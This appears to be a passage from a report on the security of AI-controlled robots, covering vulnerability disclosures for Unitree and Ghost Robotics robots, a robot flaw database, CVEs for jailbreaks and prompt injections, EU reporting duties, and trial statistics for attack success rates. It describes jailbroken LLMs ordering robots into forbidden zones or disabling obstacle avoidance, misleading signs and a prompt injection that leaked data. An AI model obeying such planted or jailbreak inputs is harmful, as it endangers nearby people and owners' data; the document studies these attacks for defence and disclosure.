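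Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered the UniPwn exploit, which gave an attacker complete control of two kinds of Unitree robot dog and two kinds of Unitree humanoid. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. BeyondMachines, a security news site, dates their first attempts at disclosure to April 2025 in one place and to 14 May in another. The researchers tried email, LinkedIn and GitHub, and Unitree set up a security address only after two weeks of discussion.

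Even counting from the later date, 129 days had passed by 20 September, when the flaws were still in the firmware. The researchers had waited longer than either a 45-day limit, which would have expired on 28 June, or a 90-day limit, which would have expired on 12 August. A matching CVE record followed on 26 September. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, includes the record and notes that the affected robots share firmware from the same original code. One repair could therefore protect several products, but without it they all remained exposed.

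Olivier Laflamme tested a takeover of the Unitree G1, which he named UniBLEed, on two robots in one room. In July 2026, Unitree fixed its cloud service so that an attacker could no longer use it to reach other people's robots. When Laflamme published on 27 August, The Hacker News could find no confirmed firmware release that fixed the flaws (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). New firmware came five days later. Modern Robotics reports that it should block the attack, but that Laflamme had not checked it himself.

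Publishing five days before the firmware was released looks hasty, although the July repair had already removed the greatest danger to strangers. Laflamme praised Unitree's security team for its speed. Laflamme had received a bounty from the company and so is not a neutral judge, but the dates support the praise better than they would have in 2025. Unitree may have learned from UniPwn, though two cases with different finders and different flaws can't establish that. A bounty is also no substitute for an independent test of the new firmware.

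INCIBE coordinated both disclosures about the Vision 60. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) covered one critical flaw and two of high severity, and warned that an attacker with full control could damage the robot or its surroundings. About nine months later, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) covered three more flaws in a different version of the software. Someone on the robot's wireless network could steer it without logging in, and someone on the local network could stop the operator from regaining control. Researchers Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio worked on both sets of flaws.

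Both advisories state that nobody had reported a solution. Ghost Robotics may have repaired something without telling INCIBE, so this doesn't prove that every robot is still vulnerable, but an owner would be wise to assume that theirs is. Neither advisory suggests a temporary measure, which is a serious omission when there is no patch. A plant engineer would at least restrict who can join the robot's network and keep people out of its reach while it operates.

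The severity scores also leave out the danger to people. INCIBE used version 4 of CVSS, the standard scoring system for security flaws. In all six records, it rated the damage to the robot itself as high and the damage to anything beyond it as none, and it left the optional field for human safety empty. A company that sorts its repairs by score would therefore treat a robot that could walk into someone the same as an office server with the same ratings. IOActive (2026), a security company, says it contributed to a separate scoring system for robots because CVSS misses safety, the robot's surroundings and the effects on other physical systems. An owner's existing hazard analysis could supply much of this information.

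Makers of industrial robots have a longer history with such reports. In 2026, Universal Robots patched a critical flaw in the software of its collaborative arms, and the company and CISA published advisories, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*. Vision 60 owners did not have a confirmed repair and official notices like these.

### What the December 2026 database counted

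Individual cases can't show how often makers fix flaws in their robots. To help show this, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, launched an open database on 2 December 2026 of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics summarises the first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

The group assessed 1,134 records and found that an attacker could exploit 897 of them (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably required some existing access to the computer, such as an account or a malicious file that a user opens.

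The group counted 255 records as specific to robots. In 167 of these (65.5%), an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and not a count of proven attacks.

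The database counts disclosed flaws, so the figure for repairs does not mean that half of all robots have unpatched flaws. One popular model with ten records counts ten times, while a model that nobody has examined doesn't count at all. A maker that invites researchers in may collect more records than one that ignores them. Where there is "no confirmed evidence" of a repair, the maker may have done nothing, quietly repaired a cloud service, or released firmware that nobody outside the company has checked. UniBLEed could count as repaired or unconfirmed, depending on how strict the group is about confirmation.

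Part of the gap between robots and AI software may have a similar cause. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a fix in the public code, while a robot's firmware is usually closed. Even so, a gap of 40 percentage points is large, and whatever the cause, it is a problem for buyers if they cannot find out whether a fix exists.

The 81 safety records need the most care. Whether a flaw can injure someone depends on the robot's speed and weight, its separate safeguards, and where people stand. A takeover that would be a nuisance in a small vacuum would be dangerous in the warehouse robot. A reviewer working from a written record has to guess at some of these details. The records are therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but their total is a poor estimate of how many robots could hurt someone.

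VicOne, the security company whose researchers organise the group, helped build the database. Its robot security laboratory, VicOne LAB R7, handles disclosures and assigns CVE numbers for robots and related AI, and the company sells protection for them. Although this commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong, it is a good reason for outside researchers to judge a sample of the 255 records without seeing the group's answers, and to publish how often their judgements match the group's.

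### Who owns a flaw in a model's behaviour?

An engineer can correct the flaws in Unitree's firmware by changing ordinary code, but a jailbroken LLM may agree to a harmful order even when all the code is working as intended. Robey and colleagues were right to tell both the AI companies and the robots' makers about RoboPAIR before publishing, since neither group could solve the problem alone. The developer of GPT-4o could train the model to refuse more orders but could not change the Jackal's controllers. Unitree, which could not retrain another company's model, could still stop the LLM from switching off the Go2's obstacle avoidance.

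The best owner for a repair is whoever can remove the hazard, which may not be whoever made the mistake. For the warehouse robot, the likely answers differ from one flaw to the next:

| Flaw | Who can repair it | Can it get a CVE? | What counts as a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM agrees to enter the forbidden zone | The model's developer, but only in part | Doubtful | A lower success rate for both old and new attacks |
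| The LLM can switch off the map check | The robot's maker | Probably | The LLM no longer has access to that function |
| Some routes bypass the map check | The robot's maker | Probably | Every route passes through the check |
| The map shows the zone in the wrong place | The operator | No, because the error is in one building | A corrected map and a routine for updating it |

The first flaw matters much less once the other three are fixed, so a researcher who can tell only one company about a dangerous jailbreak should usually choose the robot's maker. The model's developer should still hear about it, because the same LLM may control other robots whose makers the researcher has never heard of. The developer of a model with public weights, such as the Dolphins driving model, can release a better version but can't update the copies that people have already downloaded.

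### CVE numbers for jailbreaks and prompt injections

A CVE number lets makers, owners and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. The CVE programme issues numbers for product weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. These can include weaknesses exploited through language. In 2025, Microsoft assigned a number to EchoLeak, a prompt injection that could make its Copilot assistant leak a company's data. The failure was easy to describe because the data had crossed a boundary that the product was supposed to enforce.

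A jailbreak on its own is harder to fit into a record that lists affected products and versions. It may work on several companies' models, succeed in only some attempts, and stop working when a developer updates the model without changing its name, so the record would soon be out of date. A clear rule about the robot's behaviour makes the flaw easier to record. For example, a report that an unauthorised person can make a robot enter a zone that its software is supposed to close describes a product failure, not just an LLM's tendency to say yes when persuaded.

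Disclosure programmes differ in which flaws they accept. VicOne LAB R7's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* accepts reports on AI systems that control physical behaviour, including their perception and decision-making, which seems to cover a misled planner. It also accepts flaws in simulators whose results affect safety decisions. It excludes products that their makers have marked as end-of-life, so the owner of a 15-year-old robot may have to report a flaw elsewhere. Robovision, a computer vision company, automatically closes reports of physical or optical tricks that change a model's results without exploiting the underlying software. That exclusion would apparently apply to a printed note like the ones in Samarakoon and colleagues' trials.

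Robovision has a practical reason for such a rule, since nearly any vision model will misread some images and the company could get more reports than it can handle. For a robot, though, the rule would exclude some of the most relevant attacks. A better rule would accept a trick if it leads to a hazard on the maker's published list, and reject it if the model only misnames an object.

Even a programme that accepts such reports may struggle to confirm them. VicOne LAB R7 reproduces each issue before it assigns a number. An attack that works 27% of the time has about a 21% chance of failing five times in a row, so an analyst who stops after five attempts could dismiss a real flaw. The report should therefore include the number of attempts and successes, the date, the exact version of the model, the robot's mode and which safety functions were on. A test bed should record most of these anyway.

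### What counts as a repair

In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures for decades, issued a public notice about a weakness shared by a whole class of machine learning systems. The systems came from more than one company, and an attacker could make them misclassify almost any input. CERT/CC knew of no complete practical solution, but recommended training on hostile examples together with several layers of ordinary defence. A notice about a flaw in robots can also be useful without a patch, as long as it includes other protections the owner should put in place.

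Retraining an LLM can make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. If an old attack fails in all 35 trials after retraining, its true success rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. The test is also weak evidence about attacks with new wording. Makers should therefore hesitate to call a jailbreak "fixed". They should publish the attack's measured success rate and describe the barrier that still works when the LLM gives a wrong order. A repair to that barrier is closer to a normal patch, because testers can check it without a jailbreak.

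In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose ways to improve flaw reporting for general-purpose AI. They want researchers to report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. They ask developers to accept a broad range of reports and to promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. They also want a shared system that sends each report to everyone the flaw may affect, because a flaw in one developer's model often appears in another's.

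The shared system would help robots most. A researcher who misleads one robot's planner often can't find out which other robots use the same LLM, but the model's developer may know its customers. The shared system would also be the most dangerous part to get wrong, since a collection of attacks that still work on moving machines would be valuable to a criminal. The first message to robot makers could describe the hazard and the safeguard that stops it, and leave out the wording of the attack. The legal promise also has limits, because a model developer can't give permission to test a robot in someone else's warehouse, and a promise about lawsuits isn't permission to endanger the people who work there.

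### The EU's reporting duties

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products, and any severe incident that affects a product's security, to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, including most language-controlled robots, but it excludes some products, such as medical devices and those made exclusively for defence.

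The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notice. These duties also apply to products already on the market before the Act. The main duties to handle and repair vulnerabilities start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a policy for coordinated disclosure and will have to support a product for at least five years, unless its expected use is shorter. Products expected to be used for longer should get longer support.

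A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher who tests a purchased robot in good faith doesn't trigger the reporting duty, and INCIBE lists none of the six Vision 60 flaws as exploited. The duty would therefore have done little to speed up repairs in the Unitree or Vision 60 cases. The duties that begin in 2027 are more relevant to both cases.

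The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. It does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injections, but one of its recitals counts adversarial attacks among the weaknesses that makers of high-risk AI systems should consider. If an intruder puts up a misleading sign and the warehouse robot drives into the forbidden zone, the most natural reading is that the intruder has exploited a flaw in the robot and that its manufacturer must report this, even if the LLM belongs to another company. An owner who jailbreaks their own robot, or a worker who gives an ambiguous order by mistake, would not meet the condition. Regulators and courts have yet to settle the cases in between.

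A manufacturer also has to find out about an attack before the 24 hours start. The robot that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed keeps no tamper-evident logs, and the maker of such a robot might never have reliable evidence of an attack.

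## Where the comparison with industrial control systems fails

Two recent papers disagree less than they appear to about how much robot testers can borrow from older kinds of security work, because one is about what causes failures and the other is about who should look for them. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Shandong University, argues that many failures of AI-driven robots come neither from weaknesses in LLMs nor from the classic flaws of control systems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised form of the red teaming that security teams already do.

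### Four reasons to treat robots as a new problem

Ma and colleagues accept that the older theory of control system security explains many incidents, but they give four reasons why it doesn't explain the rest.

A plan can make sense and still be dangerous. A robot told to "quickly grasp a fragile glass" may interpret the request correctly and then accelerate so hard that the glass slips or breaks. Safety engineers have long distinguished between meeting a requirement and being safe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of an automated car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, speed up or swerve sharply. Ma and colleagues make a newer point about training, which is that the usual measures of a good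 LLM reply rarely include any feedback from the physical world.

They also argue that the same action can have very different results in different physical states. Pushing an object to the edge of a table may be fine during cleaning but dangerous if the object could fall on someone. They contrast this with digital systems, where identical inputs produce identical outputs. This difference distinguishes robots from chatbots much better than it distinguishes them from plants, because plants have physical states too. Opening a valve can be routine at one pressure and disastrous at another, which is why STPA requires analysts to state the context of every command.

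Another reason is that small errors grow as they pass from perception to decision to action. But the survey also lists the amplification of small disturbances by feedback among the classic failures of older control systems, which weakens this point. The kind of error seems new, though. If a robot mistakes one partly hidden object for another, its controller will move it accurately to the wrong object, and the controller's measurements will show nothing wrong. Ma and colleagues add that perception software rarely passes its uncertainty on to the planner, so the robot goes ahead when it ought to slow down or look again.

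Their last reason is that safe steps and safe components don't add up to a safe whole. Leveson and Thomas built STPA around the same observation, so it applies beyond robots, but it exposes a limit of the separate safety devices that work so well in industry. If someone orders the warehouse robot to park in front of the emergency exit, it can drive slowly, avoid everyone, stay out of the forbidden zone and stop gently. Every safeguard will have worked, but the robot will still block the way out. A float switch can prevent an overflow because engineers know the dangerous level in advance. The warehouse's owner can mark the exit as another forbidden zone, but can't list every place where a parked robot might do harm.

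Industrial engineers would therefore recognise all four reasons, although the mistaken object and the blocked exit are harder cases than they would meet in most plants. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of five differences between VLA models and LLMs that only produce text. Plant engineers face three of them: irreversible physical harm, tight time limits and errors that compound over many steps. The other two have weaker parallels in industry. Attackers can reach a VLA model through images as well as words, and they can tamper with the demonstrations used to train it. One large collection contains about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, far more than a robot's buyer could inspect.

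### The argument for continuity

Sinha and colleagues start from the attacker, who takes the easiest route, whether through the model or the software around it. The Shark vacuums and the Unitree robots support this view, since anyone who could send those machines commands directly had no need to mislead an LLM. A team that tests only the model, or only the other software, isn't imitating a real attacker.

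Sinha and colleagues use an earlier literature review to show how far apart cyber and AI red teams are. None of its 69 papers on cyber red teaming described a team exploiting an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teaming did, but none reported agreeing the terms of the test with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the system or analysing its other vulnerabilities. Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to adopt rules of engagement, which are a written agreement on the test's scope and limits, the kind of attacker to imitate and the testers' legal protection. This may be the most useful practice to borrow for tests on a machine that moves.

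Critics of this position consider AI and ordinary software fundamentally different. They want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI, and worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues accept one difference, that many flaws in models have no known fix, but they point out that this is also true of some flaws in ordinary computing. For example, Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so the industry patches particular attacks and adds other layers of defence.

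This is a convincing case for mixed teams, but a successful attack may not mean the same thing in both fields. A tester who gets past a faulty login has usually shown that anyone with the same access could do it again, whereas a jailbreak that worked once may fail on the next attempt. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that cyber red teams have mainly considered harm to organisations. A robot may endanger a passer-by who hasn't agreed to any rules of engagement.

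### A specification to test against

A PLC's program normally has a specification. If a pump must stop when a tank reaches a certain level, the tester raises the level and checks whether the pump stops. An order to walk forward has no fixed correct response because, as Robey and colleagues point out, the harm depends on whether a person is in the way. Huang and colleagues also describe research in which asking a robot to "grab" a ball instead of "pick up" the ball could change what it did, so passing a test with one wording is weak evidence that the robot would pass with another.

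The best reply is to specify the robot's movement and ignore the words it was given. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm, using a method called SARA shield. At each control step, the software takes the next small piece of the intended movement and adds a manoeuvre that stops the arm completely. It then calculates all the space that the arm and the person could each occupy until the arm has stopped. The arm makes the movement only if the two spaces don't overlap. Otherwise, it continues along the last path that passed the check, which ends in a stop. A tester can examine this rule without knowing what anyone said to the robot.

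But the rule covers only contact with a person, so the warehouse robot could still block the exit. Thumm and colleagues also assume that exactly one person is present throughout. Khlaaf suggests stating such conditions in an operational design domain, a description of the circumstances in which a system is supposed to work. The warehouse robot's domain might include a dry, level floor, a maximum load and a minimum light level. Test results would then apply only within those conditions.

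PLCs are also less predictable than critics of the industrial comparison tend to assume. A PLC's specification covers the messages that its designers expected, and old controllers can behave very strangely when they receive others. The robot arm in Duggan's report, for example, swung 180 degrees in response to a ping. Sinha and colleagues add that closed or badly documented software can be as opaque to a tester as an AI model. The remaining difference is that engineers can often send the same message to a spare controller, reproduce the fault and correct it. An LLM may not repeat its mistake, and even if it does, there is usually no single line of code to correct.

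### Inputs that must stay open

A plant's owner can put the control network behind firewalls and one-way gateways, and many controllers depend on that protection. Ma and colleagues note that older PLC protocols assume a trusted network and that many field devices accept commands with little or no authentication. A robot that takes spoken orders and navigates by camera needs to take in voices and images to do its job, so anyone nearby can give it input by speaking or holding up a sign.

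The industrial perimeter is less complete than this contrast suggests. Triton's intruders came through a badly configured firewall, and a firewall can't protect a sensor from the physical world. Ma and colleagues describe attacks that disturbed gyroscopes with sound and led drones off course with counterfeit satellite signals, without breaking into a computer. Still, a false reading may make a PLC let a tank overflow, but it doesn't change the level the PLC is set to hold, whereas a sign can give a language-controlled robot a new goal.

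A robot's designers can move the security perimeter inwards, leaving the microphone and camera open but letting only permitted commands reach the motors. Industrial plants do something similar when they put controllers behind a gateway while office staff still read email from strangers. This design is the strongest reply to the objection, and it works well for the forbidden zone. It works less well where nobody can say in advance which commands to permit, so an open input is most dangerous in a robot that also lacks a clear specification.

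### Models that change after the test

A PLC may run much the same program for years, but a company that hosts an LLM can replace the model overnight without changing anything on the robot. A report on last month's tests may then describe a model the robot no longer uses.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes labelling each piece of test evidence with the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change would invalidate only the evidence that depends on the changed part. Srivastava presents this as an untested proposal, but it fits the warehouse robot well. A new LLM would invalidate the measured refusal rate but not the measured stopping distances, which remain valid until someone changes the brakes, the load or the floor. An owner who expects to change the model often should therefore spend most of the testing budget on the parts that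 change slowly.

The scheme fails if the owner never hears about the change. A contract can require the LLM's provider to keep a fixed version and give notice before withdrawing it. The owner can also send the LLM the same set of orders every morning, with the motors disconnected, and compare the replies. That should reveal a large change but could easily miss a small one. If an update causes dangerous plans for 1% of orders, a daily set of 50 independent orders has about a 60% chance of producing no dangerous plans.

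Engineers at industrial plants also patch software and adjust set points, but they must test and record each change first. This procedure depends on the plant's own staff controlling the changes, but another company controls changes to a hosted model.

### People within reach

The simplest way to protect people from a factory robot is to keep them away from it, for example with a fence. This won't work for many of the robots for which spoken orders would be most useful, because they have to work close to people, as when helping a patient out of bed.

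*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that Siemens researchers put to work in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain monitors the open side. If a person or the robot breaks the beams, a safety PLC sends the robot a stop command, and the robot can't resume until someone resets the system. The researchers could assess this chain by ordinary industrial methods up to the moment when the command left the PLC. They couldn't assess the robot's response that way, because a walking humanoid needs power to keep its balance. The robot moved a one-inch cube under a PLC's control and had no LLM, but a cell like this would also protect people from a robot whose LLM had been misled, as long as the robot stopped when commanded.

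Without a fence, the robot has to allow for how far a person can move while the robot is stopping. The usual industrial assumption is that a person moves at 2 metres per second in any direction. The warehouse robot takes 1.7 seconds to stop from its working speed, including its reaction time. A person could cover 3.4 metres in that time while the robot covers another 1.4. The robot would therefore have to begin stopping whenever someone came within nearly five metres, so it would hardly move in a busy aisle.

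Thumm and colleagues reduce this margin by predicting people's movements from camera images. For each person, their method reserves less than a seventh of the volume that the industrial assumption requires. But safety then depends on a learned model of how people move, so their software also checks for unfamiliar inputs and falls back on an earlier prediction when it finds one.

### How many trials are enough

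A PLC in the same state should respond to the same input in the same way, so a few repetitions of an attack may be enough. An LLM's responses vary, so testers have to estimate the attack's success rate, *p*. The probability that all *n* independent trials succeed is *pⁿ*. If they all succeed, the 95% lower limit on *p* is 0.05^(1/*n*), the value that makes this probability 5%. If they all fail, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

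| Result | True success rate, at 95% one-sided confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 successes in 5 trials | Above about 55% |
| 35 successes in 35 trials | Above about 92% |
| No success in 35 trials | Below about 8% |
| No success in 299 trials | Below 1% |
| No success in 2,995 trials | Below 0.1% |

It is much easier to prove a robot vulnerable than to prove it safe. In Robey and colleagues' keep-out zone tests, five successes in five trials are enough to show that an attack usually works. Five failures would still have been compatible with a true success rate of 45%. The scores of 35 out of 35 combine seven tasks, so the 92% limit applies to the average over those tasks and not to each one.

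Robot researchers rarely run enough trials to show that a failure is rare. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that statisticians have known for decades how many trials this takes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes one team's standard of 50 hardware runs per task and condition, which is high for the field. Fifty runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. A test plan that allows for one failure needs far more trials than one that allows for none, and takes 473 to show a rate below 1%.

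Comparing two systems also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials of each system. Graded measurements can reduce the number needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a case where researchers needed 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a difference, but only 18 when they scored how far the robot had got. This is another reason to record how close the warehouse robot came to the line, not only whether it crossed.

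All these limits assume independent trials with the same underlying probability. *CORE-RL* (2026) meets this assumption by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every run. Physical trials often don't meet it, because they share an operator, a room or a badly adjusted camera. In an extreme case, 300 trials might consist of 30 groups of ten, with the same outcome throughout each group. They would be only as informative as 30 independent trials, so a clean result would support a rate below 9.5% instead of below 1%.

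An adaptive attacker, who chooses each attempt based on the last, breaks the assumption more thoroughly. A run of 299 trials without a successful attack limits the success rate only for orders like the ones the testers tried. The attacker is looking for a different kind of order, and if one exists that always works, the relevant success rate is 100%. In the simulated nuclear control room, fresh attacks did far better than recorded ones, and most of the recorded attacks that succeeded worked on only one of the four models. Even an attacker who learns nothing benefits from trying repeatedly, since an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who waits until the system has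 passed before acting.

The cut-off device at the boundary is easier to test against an attacker than the robot's handling of language commands. An attacker might choose the robot's speed and load, but both have maximum values, so testers can measure the stopping distance at the worst combination. They can't test commands this way because nobody knows which sentence would be the worst.

### Failures per attempt and failures per hour

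Industrial safety standards often use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Thumm and colleagues explain that robots working with people commonly need to reach "performance level d", which means between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop system with much lower rates, about 0.9 failures per billion hours for the part that detects the button press and 5 per billion for the part that evaluates it.

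Engineers calculate such figures from data on the components: how long the parts last, what share of their failures would be dangerous, how many of those the system detects, and whether one cause could disable two duplicate channels at once. Measuring the rate directly would take too long, because showing a rate below one per million hours with 95% confidence requires about three million hours without a failure, or some 340 years with one robot. Ding and colleagues found no comparable figure for the humanoid's own stopping response, and an LLM has no component data of this kind.

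A jailbreak's success rate is measured per attempt, so it is closer to the other industrial measure, the probability of failure on demand. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that the standard uses this measure for safety functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, and an hourly rate for those it needs more often. Converting a probability per demand into an hourly rate requires the number of demands per hour. With one attempt per hour, a success rate of 1% would mean one dangerous order every 100 hours on average. If nothing else stopped the robot, that would be 10,000 times the highest rate that level d allows. The attacker decides how often to try, so testers can't measure the number of attempts per hour in advance.

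Thumm and colleagues come closer than most to an hourly failure rate for a learned system. They put the rate of dangerous failures for their motion predictions below 0.95 per million hours, with 99.999% confidence, but call this "necessary but not sufficient" for level d. The rate applies to test conditions in which the person spent only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If the risk is proportional to that time, a person who stayed there constantly would face about 26 times the risk, far outside the range for level d. The rate also covers only ordinary human movement, not attempts to fool the cameras.

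The industrial figures have a similar gap. They describe random hardware faults, and Khlaaf agrees with Leveson and Thomas that software doesn't fail at random. A failure rate calculated for the refinery's safety controllers could have been accurate and still have left out Triton, because the intrusion was not a random fault.
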